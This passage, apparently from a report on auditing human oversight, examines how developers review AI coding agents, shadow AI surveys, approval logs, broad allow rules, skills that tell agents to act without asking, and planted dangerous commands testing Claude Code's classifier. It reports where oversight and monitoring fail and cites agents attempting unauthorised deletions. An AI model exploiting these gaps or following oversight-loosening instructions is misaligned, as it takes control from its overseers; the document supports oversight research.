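- Co-planning: drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces.
- Real-time monitoring: watching the agent's steps and stopping it if it goes wrong.
- Post hoc review: checking the finished work.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, possibly because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. They mostly described reviewing the work afterward. This is a problem for procedures that rely on a person to stop a dangerous action while the agent is working. A tester who looks only at permission prompts would also miss the precautions of a developer who had already blocked the worst actions in the settings.

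The developers found the finished work hard to review because there was a lot of code and they hadn't written it. They used four shortcuts: they trusted the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done, skimmed its output and explanations, deferred to it on subjects they didn't know, and treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer asked the agent to run the tests and show him the results, which were easier to check than the code. Another thought nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee the tests.

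Several participants acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests. Even good tests can miss security problems, because they normally check that a program does what somebody wanted. A function that exports a sales report could pass every test and also send a copy to an outside address, unless somebody had thought to test for that.

Developers varied widely in how closely they checked agents' work. One claimed to read and approve every line, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. A third had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". He may have fully complied with a rule to review all code, but it's doubtful how much he could have caught.

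Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for developers who face more code than they can read, but the interviews don't show how many faults get through or whether anyone broke a rule. Koppel and colleagues compared what nurses did with hospital policy, whereas this study describes what developers did without comparing it with written procedures. A company using the method would have to add that comparison. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells coding agents, and 12 of the 17 participants were colleagues there. The participants were experienced users at well-equipped firms, so people with less time or skill may rely on the shortcuts more.

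### Banned tools and rules that nobody can find

Outside interviewers can sometimes learn what employees hide from their managers. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, most in mid-2024 and the rest in early 2025. Eight worked at companies that banned generative AI, and five admitted using it secretly. To protect these participants' identities, the researchers reported this finding without the participant code numbers they used elsewhere.

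Many of their reasons concerned accessibility. A screen reader reads the screen aloud piece by piece, so a blind developer can't glance at a page to find an error. One participant said that searching code character by character could take a whole day, whereas ChatGPT could point him to the missing bracket. A ban on AI therefore slows him down far more than it slows a sighted colleague. The same rule might use a few minutes of one person's compliance budget and all of another's. Some participants felt that they had to choose between breaking the rule and being slower than their colleagues. Many of these violations look like what safety researchers call situational, because the workplace lacked an accessible way to do the job. But some participants didn't want to give up the extra productivity.

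Three participants used the tools on personal laptops, which their employers didn't monitor. Another, who sometimes supervised other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use. A participant whose company allowed certain models still told it only vaguely what he was doing, because he feared that details would lead to new restrictions.

Other employees may break a rule because they don't know what it is. For his master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, *Governing Shadow Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Semionovas (2026) interviewed six managers and four other employees from six organisations. He concluded that managers tend to describe policies and approval processes as already in place, while employees find them unclear or hard to locate. At a large electronics manufacturer, the digital innovation manager mentioned a list of approved AI tools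 but doubted that all employees could see it. A sales support engineer there knew of no central place to look.

Managers and staff don't divide as neatly as the conclusion suggests. The manufacturer's security operations lead, also a manager, didn't know of a list either and considered the company's preferred tool a recommendation. There were only five interviews at this company, so the difference may depend more on how closely someone works with the policy's writers than on rank.

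The finding matters to a tester because an employee who uses an unapproved chatbot after failing to find the list has made a mistake rather than deliberately worked around the procedure. The tester could easily check for this first by asking twenty employees to find out whether a particular tool is approved and recording how many get the right answer within five minutes.

Semionovas also ran into the main weakness of interviewing when many potential participants hesitated to discuss AI use that might break company policy, even with a promise of full anonymity. The more cautious ones declined to take part, so his sample probably leaves out some of the people who had most to tell. An executive at a security and defence group described another problem, in which staff get a result from ChatGPT and load it into the approved tool to appear compliant. As with the copied wristbands, the official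 record would not show the workaround.

### What surveys can establish about shadow AI

A survey can help estimate how common such behaviour is, but much depends on the questions. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. The data appear to come from early 2024. While 103 respondents reported that their employer had a policy on such tools, 121 reported none or didn't know of one.

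Respondents with a policy used ChatGPT about as often as those without one, but for more kinds of task (3.31 on average against 2.66). They also scored slightly higher on eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, with 39% correct against 34%, a difference of about half a statement. Answers of "unsure" counted as wrong, so the low scores reflect both false beliefs and uncertainty.

Nirschl and colleagues interpret the results as a benefit of having policies, though they acknowledge that organisations with policies may already have been more aware of privacy. An employee who had never noticed the company's policy would also have been counted in the group without one. People who pay attention to policies probably also know more about data handling, so the gap in knowledge could appear even if the policies taught employees nothing.

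The survey doesn't measure compliance either. It asked respondents which restrictions their employer imposed, and 47 reported that they had to anonymise what they entered, but it didn't ask whether they did so. A survey of shadow AI has to ask about behaviour as well as rules, and small changes in wording can greatly alter the result. The next table gives invented figures for a company of 1,000 employees who all answer honestly.

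| Question | Employees who answer yes | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever used an AI tool for work? | 600 | 60% |
| Have you ever used one that your employer did not supply? | 400 | 40% |
| In the past month, have you used one that you knew was not approved? | 100 | 10% |
| In the past month, have you put confidential data into such a tool? | 20 | 2% |

A report could call any of the last three figures the rate of shadow AI. If only people who use AI were surveyed, the 40% would become 67% (400 ÷ 600). The second question would also count someone who once used a free chatbot to shorten a public announcement when the company had no rule about it. The third question comes closest to measuring workarounds, because it covers a recent period and what the employee knew. It leaves out people who never learned that the tool was unapproved, so a survey needs a separate question to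 find them.

The sample matters as much as the wording. Nirschl and colleagues recruited people who already used ChatGPT, partly through a website that pays research participants, so their results can't show what share of a workforce uses it. Five of eight people (62.5%) admitted covert use to Cha and colleagues. Even if the eight had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 91%, and they were not random and had an unusually strong reason to use the tools. None of these studies estimates how common shadow AI is among employees in general. That would require something like a random sample from payroll records, with a count of the people who refused to answer.

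It also matters who pays for the survey. A company that sells software for detecting shadow AI benefits from an alarming figure. It can get one without falsifying anything if it asks the broadest question and surveys only heavy users. University researchers also have reasons to want a striking result, but Nirschl and colleagues published their full questionnaire and data, so readers can see what the percentages refer to. Academic or official surveys are therefore a better starting point than vendors' figures. Still, even an academic survey deserves little trust if it leaves out the exact questions, the method of recruitment and the response rate, and a vendor's survey that reports them might be useful.

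Even a well-designed survey depends on people admitting that they broke a rule. A method known as randomised response gives them some protection. Each respondent privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. On a one they answer yes, and on a six they answer no, whatever the truth. On any other number they answer truthfully. No single yes proves anything, but the researcher can still estimate the true share:

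true share = (share answering yes − 1/6) ÷ (4/6)

If 30% answer yes, the estimate is 20%. With 400 respondents, the protection widens the margin of error to about 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The method works only if respondents understand and trust the instructions, and a nervous employee may still answer no after rolling a one.

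## Reading compliance from logs, settings and case files

A tester can also read the records operators leave of their work, without asking them whether they broke the rules. Software logs approvals, a settings file contains the rules an agent runs under, and a police file lists the evidence behind an arrest. A tester can cover thousands of decisions this way, and operators who don't expect anyone to read the records have little reason to change their behaviour. But most records are kept for other purposes, such as billing or fixing faults, and often lack the information a tester needs.

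| Record | What a tester can count | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval log | Prompts approved and refused | Whether anyone read them, and commands that ran without a prompt |
| Time to decision | Approvals that came too fast for reading | What the operator did during a long pause |
| Settings file | Operators who have turned a check off | Which settings applied in a given session |
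| Network traffic | Connections to AI services | The content sent, and anything done on a phone or home computer |
| Case file | Decisions with the required evidence on file | Checks that nobody wrote down |

Time to decision is better evidence that an operator didn't read something than that she did. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a 40-word command takes ten seconds. A developer who approved it after one second probably hadn't read it all, unless she had watched the agent write it or had seen the same command before. One who took five minutes may have been away from her desk. Long breaks also distort the mean. If a developer approves nine commands after two seconds each and a tenth after a 45-minute lunch, his mean time is over four and a half minutes, but his median is two seconds.

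Network traffic has similar gaps. It can show that an office computer contacted a chatbot's address, but a web page with a built-in chat window may contact the same address even if nobody types anything. If staff use personal accounts at a service the company has licensed, approved and unapproved use can look identical. The amount of data sent helps a little, since uploading a large spreadsheet looks different from opening a page.

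None of these records contains the operator's reasons. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, quotes one who often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". In an approval log, those approvals would look the same as a careful operator's.

### From a raw log to a compliance rate

Suppose a company requires developers to review every command that deletes data. A tester could work out compliance from its logs as follows.

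1. Fix the rule, the period and the operators it covers.
2. List the opportunities from a record that operators don't control, such as the operating system's own list of commands that ran.
3. Match each command to its prompt, the decision and the settings at the time. Clocks that differ by a minute can make an approval appear to come after the command it allowed.
4. Remove duplicates. An agent that retries a failed command five times may create five entries for one decision.
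5. Mark each opportunity as followed, broken or unknown, using a definition chosen beforehand.
6. Check a random sample from each group by hand, because an error in the matching can misplace hundreds of records at once.
7. Calculate the rate, with limits that allow for the unknown cases.

The last step matters because dropping the unknowns hides how uncertain the compliance rate is. Suppose 1,000 deletions ran. Developers reviewed 720 and failed to review 130, and the records for the other 150 are missing. Excluding those 150 deletions gives a compliance rate of 84.7% (720 ÷ 850). But the true rate could be as low as 72% if developers reviewed none of the 150, or as high as 87% if they reviewed them all.

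Which end of the range is more likely depends on why the records are missing. If a server failed for a day, the missing commands probably resemble the rest. If some developers turned logging off, they may well have skipped the review too. The tester can investigate a random 30 of the 150 missing commands, perhaps through backups. If developers had reviewed 12 of those 30, the best estimate would be that they reviewed about 60 of the 150, which would put overall compliance at 78%.

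Detailed logs also amount to surveillance of staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI companies hand their research and development over to AI systems. One is software that records how researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI outputs, and the paper warns that employees may have privacy concerns. Command logs can be worse because they may include passwords or client names.

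A tester can replace operators' names with codes and still see whether 20 failures came from one person or from 20. She can delete the command text after scoring and agree with managers that nobody will use the results for discipline. Staff should know about the analysis, but if they learn that approvals are timed, some will wait ten seconds before clicking.

Strong privacy protection makes errors harder to find. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify interactions, and privacy limits prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Checks on internal data showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved in an action, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The study's estimate that 73% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public programming interface had a human in the loop is therefore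 an upper bound, although customers may review work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Refusals had therefore fallen from 7% to 3%. Developers may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the more cautious developers may have moved to another mode. The approval rate can't distinguish between these, because it depends on three quantities:

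approval rate = 1 − [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the share of prompts that deserve refusal, c is the catch rate and f is the false-block rate. In the table, three reviewers each see 10,000 prompts, 300 of which deserve refusal, so b is 3%.

| Reviewer | Bad commands refused (of 300) | Sound commands refused (of 9,700) | Approval rate | Bad commands let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
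| Catches half | 150 | 150 | 97% | 150 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 9 | 291 | 97% | 291 |

The approval rate is more informative if the tester knows b. If 10% of prompts deserved refusal, reviewers who refused 3% can't have caught more than 30% of the bad ones. If only 0.1% deserved it, most of the commands they refused were safe. Anthropic gives no figure for b, but thinks most prompts are probably for routine, safe commands. It still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may, but Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of whether they do.

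A company can estimate b for itself by having experts judge a sample of past prompts. It should sample approvals and refusals separately, because refusals are rare. Suppose developers approved 9,700 prompts and refused 300. The experts judge all 300 refusals and find that 120 were right. They also judge 970 of the approvals, a tenth of the total, and find eight that the developers should have refused, which suggests about 80 in all 9,700. That makes about 200 bad commands, of which the developers caught 120, or 60%. Because the estimate of missed commands depends on only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 43% to 78%.

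Developers may well read plans more carefully than individual prompts, but the rejection rates of 39% and 3% don't establish this, because a plan contains many steps. Suppose a developer finds 3% of steps unacceptable and rejects any plan with at least one such step. If the steps are independent, she will reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39), even if she reads plans and individual prompts equally carefully.

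### Settings that remove the prompt

An approval log contains only the prompts that appeared. Developers can prevent many prompts by adding an allow rule, which lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. Anthropic found that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created such a rule by hand for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

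Some allow rules are sensible, such as one that lets the agent list files. But 5% of users allowed any shell command, and 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python command lets an agent write and run a script that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up 48% of users, or nearly everyone who had written a rule. An auditor who counts the rules without checking what each one permits would miss this.

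Permission checks are off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, but this figure doesn't show how many people turn them off. Suppose 100 developers run 1,000 sessions a week. If ten of them run 25 sessions each, all with the checks off, they account for the whole 25%. The company could then talk to those ten people instead of retraining everyone. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does it every day.

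None of these figures measures compliance, because Claude Code offers these settings as features. Turning off prompts might break a rule at a bank, but not on a hobbyist's own laptop. To measure compliance, a tester has to compare the settings with the organisation's procedure. This would be easier with a list of the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none, which is one of the measures Chan and colleagues propose. If the list requires approval for deletions and 12 of 40 developers have the broad Python rule, the tester has found 12 people whose agents could delete data without approval. She would need the command logs to find out whether any of the agents did.

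She would also need to know which mode each session used, because the same settings file can have different effects in two sessions on the same day. Auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans since 14 August 2026, ignores the broadest allow rules but leaves them in the file. They apply again when the developer switches to another mode.

Skills are another way to loosen oversight without changing the settings. A skill is a shared set of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it, and it might include a line telling the agent to publish changes without asking. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. About 88,000 (5.8%) contained at least one instruction that loosens human oversight, and 16.9% contained at least one that tightens it. In a hand-labelled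 sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally rather than only in certain situations, such as automated tests.

The 5.8% figure is an estimate from a program trained on hand-labelled examples. In a check, the program found 61% of the instructions that loosened oversight, and 70% of the instructions it flagged did loosen it, so the true share is probably higher. A simple keyword search would have been unreliable because "push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps but tightens it under the heading "Never".

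About 12,500 of the skills in the study combined a loosening instruction with a risky ability, such as running destructive commands or using administrator rights. However, the study counts published files, and some may have no users. A skill also can't simply switch off a prompt that the software enforces, though it can tell the agent to use a command option that avoids one. A company can collect skills along with settings from its developers' machines, since a developer may have installed a skill without reading it.

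### How oversight changes with experience

Developers who turn off approvals may supervise the agent in some other way. Anthropic looked for signs of this in data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

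Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of coding agent users, offers the related hypothesis that developers who watch and interrupt an agent review its approval requests less closely. If so, their interruptions should also count as oversight.

But many interruptions have nothing to do with security. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action isn't listed separately among the top five reasons, though it could fall under "correction". The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a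 developer who looked away briefly could miss the chance to interrupt. To use interruptions as evidence of oversight, a tester would have to count only those that stopped an action the rule prohibits.

The comparison also doesn't show that individual users changed. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, while more cautious people used it less or stopped. A tester with access to the logs could check this by following the same users from their first session to their 750th.

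The denominator also matters here. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A developer can interrupt more often per turn and still intervene less per session if the sessions have fewer turns. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people paid less attention, and the count alone doesn't show which.

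### Police files after a facial recognition match

Case files can be better evidence of compliance than click logs, because the operator has to explain the decision. Police departments' policies commonly treat a facial recognition match as a lead and require officers to find other evidence before making an arrest. For an investigation published in January 2025, Washington Post reporters examined police reports and other documents from 23 departments with detailed records of their use of the software. In 15 of those departments, across 12 states, officers had arrested people after a match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this went against the department's own policy.

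An officer could have checked an alibi and not written it down, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the check never happened. But the report has to justify the arrest, which gives officers a strong reason to list whatever evidence they have. A gap in a police report is therefore stronger evidence of a skipped check than a gap in a form that nobody reads.

The investigation doesn't show how often officers broke the rule. A department counts among the 15 whether it made one such arrest or 50, and departments that keep detailed records may differ from the rest. To calculate a rate, a department would need to use the software's search log to find every arrest that followed a match, then read a random sample of the case files and check that each contains independent evidence dated before the arrest.

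The department would also have to define "independent". If a witness picks the suspect out of a set of photographs, that may not be independent confirmation, because the software chose him for his resemblance to the person in the original image and the witness could easily make the same mistake. A scorer who accepts any second piece of evidence would still mark that file as compliant.

### Recordings that managers rarely watched

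Good records are of little use if nobody looks at them. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone, which company policy prohibited.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Uber's managers rarely checked whether operators followed the rules, even though the vehicle had a camera facing the operator that would have let them do so. It listed the company's ineffective oversight of its operators among the factors that contributed to the crash. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each vehicle, who might have objected to the phone use.

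Managers wouldn't have needed to watch every recording. If an operator uses her phone on one trip in five, a manager who watches ten randomly chosen recordings of her trips has about an 89% chance of seeing her do so at least once (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). As with shadowing, a small sample would probably miss rarer behaviour.

An organisation can easily keep logs of its AI agents that nobody reads. A tester can check by counting how many of last quarter's logs anyone opened, and how long after the logged events. If nobody opened any, compliance with a policy that "managers review agent logs" is zero, however complete the logs are.

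### Tracking defects that turn up after review

Even a complete log of reviews doesn't show whether they worked. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies look back at work that AI systems produced and record the defects that came to light. The work could include code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how someone monitored a training run, with a random selection of each. For every item, the company would record:

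- whether a person reviewed it, and what kind of review it was
- how much AI systems helped with the review
- any defects, such as bugs, security weaknesses or wrong settings
- when each defect was found: during review, afterwards but before the work went into use, or once it was in use
- how severe each defect was.

The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, broken down by severity and level of oversight. Chan and colleagues present this as a measure of the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI work needs and the oversight it gets.

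Records must show when each defect was found, because the number of defects left after review depends on the AI system as well as the reviewers. Suppose one team's agent introduces defects in 10% of code changes and reviewers catch half of them. Another team's agent introduces defects in 5%, and reviewers catch none. Both teams have defects in 5% of their finished changes, but only the first team's records will include defects found during review.

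Recent work tends to look better than it is, because some defects take months to appear. If reviewers found 40 defects in January's changes and ten more turned up by June, the catch rate for January is at most 80%. The rate for May could seem higher just because those changes have been in use for only a few weeks. The company should compare each month's changes at the same age, say 90 days after they went into use.

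Companies usually give risky changes the closest review, so those changes may still have more defects afterwards than trivial ones that somebody glanced at. That would not mean close review causes defects. A company could get a fairer comparison by choosing a tenth of its routine changes at random for close review and comparing their defects with those in the rest.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the scheme as low to moderate. People often disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and many outputs are partly human and partly AI work. Companies may also define human review differently. Tests and later checks can miss defects too, and they may be better at finding human errors than AI errors, so a low defect count could reflect weak detection rather than good review.

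## Planting a dangerous request to see whether the operator stops it

A company that tracks defects learns only about the ones somebody finds. Dangerous requests from an AI agent are especially hard to study this way because they are rare and an operator who approves one may never learn of the mistake. If one permission prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer sees 200 prompts a day, she will get a dangerous one about every 50 working days. If she approves it, the approval will look like any other in her log.

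Testers can plant a fault instead of waiting for one to occur. They put a known error or dangerous request into the operator's work and record how the operator responds. Because they know the correct response and how many faults they planted, they can calculate the catch rate directly.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airports have tested their security screeners this way for more than twenty years, with a technique called threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, at a random position. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, she examines the bag again without it, since the passenger might also be carrying a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. A screener who doesn't respond to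 a projected image in time gets a message that she missed it.

Machines typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate (the share of projected items they detect) falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the scores deserve this much weight. They analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first estimated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners instead of chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the average hit rate was below 90%. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the effect of using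 more images:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the current reliability and k is the new number of images divided by the current number. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, 200 give about 0.82 and 400 give about 0.90.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. By the last six months of the study, a screener had to see 324 images for the scores to reach 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. An airport that used those scores to decide who needed retraining would have been choosing partly by luck. The scores had become less informative because the average hit rate had risen, leaving less difference between screeners. The screeners may have become better at the job or learned to recognise the images.

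Harder images help make individual screeners' scores more reliable. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For cabin bags, where nearly everyone scored highly, the correlation was only 0.33 over seven months. For hold baggage, which had harder images, it was 0.94 over sixteen months.

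A reliable score may not predict how well someone finds real weapons, so Buser and colleagues compared screeners' projection scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those with better projection scores found more, though the relationship was modest. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average would find roughly 85%.

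Hit rates were higher for projected images than in covert tests, so an airport can't assume that a screener who detects 90% of projected weapons would stop 90% of real ones. One likely reason is that some projections look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of projected images for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and the screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene. Projection scores are better for comparing screeners or years than for estimating how many weapons get through.

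Operators can also increase their hit rate by raising the alarm more often. Among Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin screeners, the rate of alarms on bags without a projection ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of these bags contained real prohibited items, and the system couldn't separate the correct alarms from the false ones. Hold baggage screeners never see the passengers, so the software can show them complete images of bags that don't exist. These can include harmless bags, which allows the system to identify false alarms.

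### Planting a fault in an AI procedure

The same method suits permission prompts because they also arrive in a stream, need a quick decision and are nearly always harmless. For example, a test could check whether developers follow a company rule to refuse any command that deletes data outside the assigned task.

1. Choose a fault that the rule covers. While the agent is repairing a web page, for example, a prompt might ask to delete the customer database. Two people who know the rule should agree independently that the right answer is to refuse. The tester needs several such commands, from blatant to subtle, because a fault that everyone catches says little about the others.
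2. Make it harmless. The simplest way is to change only the text on the screen, so that approving it runs the original, safe command. The tester should try both answers beforehand, and warn the duty lead so that a developer who raises the alarm doesn't set off a real emergency response.
3. Hide the timing. The tester draws a random position for each developer, say between the 1st and the 100th prompt. If everyone gets the planted command on Tuesday morning, the first person to spot it will warn the rest.
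4. Record the decision. The record should include the exact text, the answer, the time taken and whether the developer opened the full command. It should also cover the ordinary prompts, along with a few planted commands that look alarming but are authorised, so that the tester can calculate a false-block rate.
5. Debrief the developer. A developer who never read the command needs a different remedy from one who read it and thought the database was a test copy.

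Airport screeners get feedback within seconds, so each projection also trains them. In a one-off test of developers, early feedback would alert those who haven't yet taken part, so the tester might wait until everyone has finished. But if a developer thinks they have deleted the customer database, the tester should tell them the truth before they go home. Testers also have to decide whether staff must consent to the deception, a question that unannounced drills raise too.

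How many commands to plant depends on what the company wants to know. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the machines projected items onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a developer with 200 prompts a day would see about six planted commands a day, or 100 in about 17 working days. That might be enough to compare developers, but it would make dangerous commands far more common than usual, and people are better at finding things they come across often. Planting one command each for many developers would give a better estimate of how a whole team performs on an ordinary day.

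ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists a similar test, "mystery shopping exercises", as an option for organisations whose staff review AI decisions. In these exercises, a reviewer who disagrees with the AI system then receives deliberately misleading information. This seems designed to test whether reviewers stand by their own judgement, whereas a planted command tests whether they notice a problem.

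### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 come from a controlled study that used a planted command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

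Anthropic compared the testers with the AI classifier that checks commands in auto mode. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

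| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With a catch rate p and n testers, the 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a catch rate of 13.6% among 1,053 testers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.5% to 15.7%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the interval needs no correction for repeated trials. Sampling error therefore can't explain the low catch rate. But the interval doesn't show whether the testers behaved like developers at work, and a single trial is far too little to judge any one tester.

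The table also suggests that a person would add little as a second check on the classifier. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed, perhaps because the latter were less obviously dangerous.

This matters for auto mode because Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user may pay more attention then, since repeated blocks are a sign of trouble, but the study didn't test this.

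### How much of the failure was fatigue

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, a difference of 36 out of the 910 they approved. Some fatigue may already have set in during the early prompts. But about five in six testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it, so shorter sessions alone would not have solved the problem.

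How far the catch rate fell is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late. If no group's catch rate was above 17%, at most about 300 testers saw it late, since a larger number would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. The number may have been far lower. If it was 100, a 5% catch rate would mean that five people caught the command, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 11%.

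Anthropic also doesn't explain how it decided when the dangerous prompt would appear. If it appeared late mostly for people who rushed through their prompts, the figures might partly reflect differences between hasty and careful testers. Placing the dangerous prompt at a random position for each tester would rule this out.

### What the comparison leaves out

The testers had little reason to protect the files. The code wasn't theirs, and as paid study participants they might reasonably have assumed, correctly, that the study's designers had made the environment safe. A developer who knows that the database holds her customers' orders would probably look harder at a command to delete it. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and they may have been less distracted than a developer with a release due that afternoon. It's hard to tell whether,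 overall, they were more or less careful than developers are at work.

It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled the people who use Claude Code. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption. It doesn't break down the results by experience, so readers can't tell whether senior engineers did better.

Every planted command was a clearly dangerous request that replaced an ordinary one. Real agents often fail in less obvious ways. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. That job might have belonged to a colleague. The command would have looked like a sensible next step, so a reviewer could read it carefully and still approve it.

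Such cases are harder for the classifier too. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions, with a confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it also missed some dangerous actions.

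Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After the changes, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic examples that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it. The 89% catch rate and these miss rates all depend on the version of the classifier and on the faults in the test.

The number of different commands also matters, but Anthropic doesn't report it. If there were only ten, the classifier would score about 89% by always blocking nine and always allowing the other. Its score would then rest on ten decisions repeated many times, and would be much less certain than a score from 1,053 independent trials. The human result would be less affected, because 1,053 different people made the decisions, but it would still apply only to those ten commands.

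Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands (the false-block rate), so a reader can't rule out that they refused 13.6% of all commands at random. If they refused about 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code users do, they were at least somewhat better than chance at spotting the dangerous one. In March, Anthropic published a false-block rate for the classifier of 0.4% across 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. But those actions came from a different test, so the classifier's two figures don't describe its performance on a single set of commands.

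Finally, Anthropic's interest in promoting auto mode could have influenced the test. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which gives some protection against biased scoring. It doesn't protect against bias in the choice of commands, which Anthropic hasn't published, or in the choice of comparison. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", which is a fair question for a default setting. Anthropic had conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

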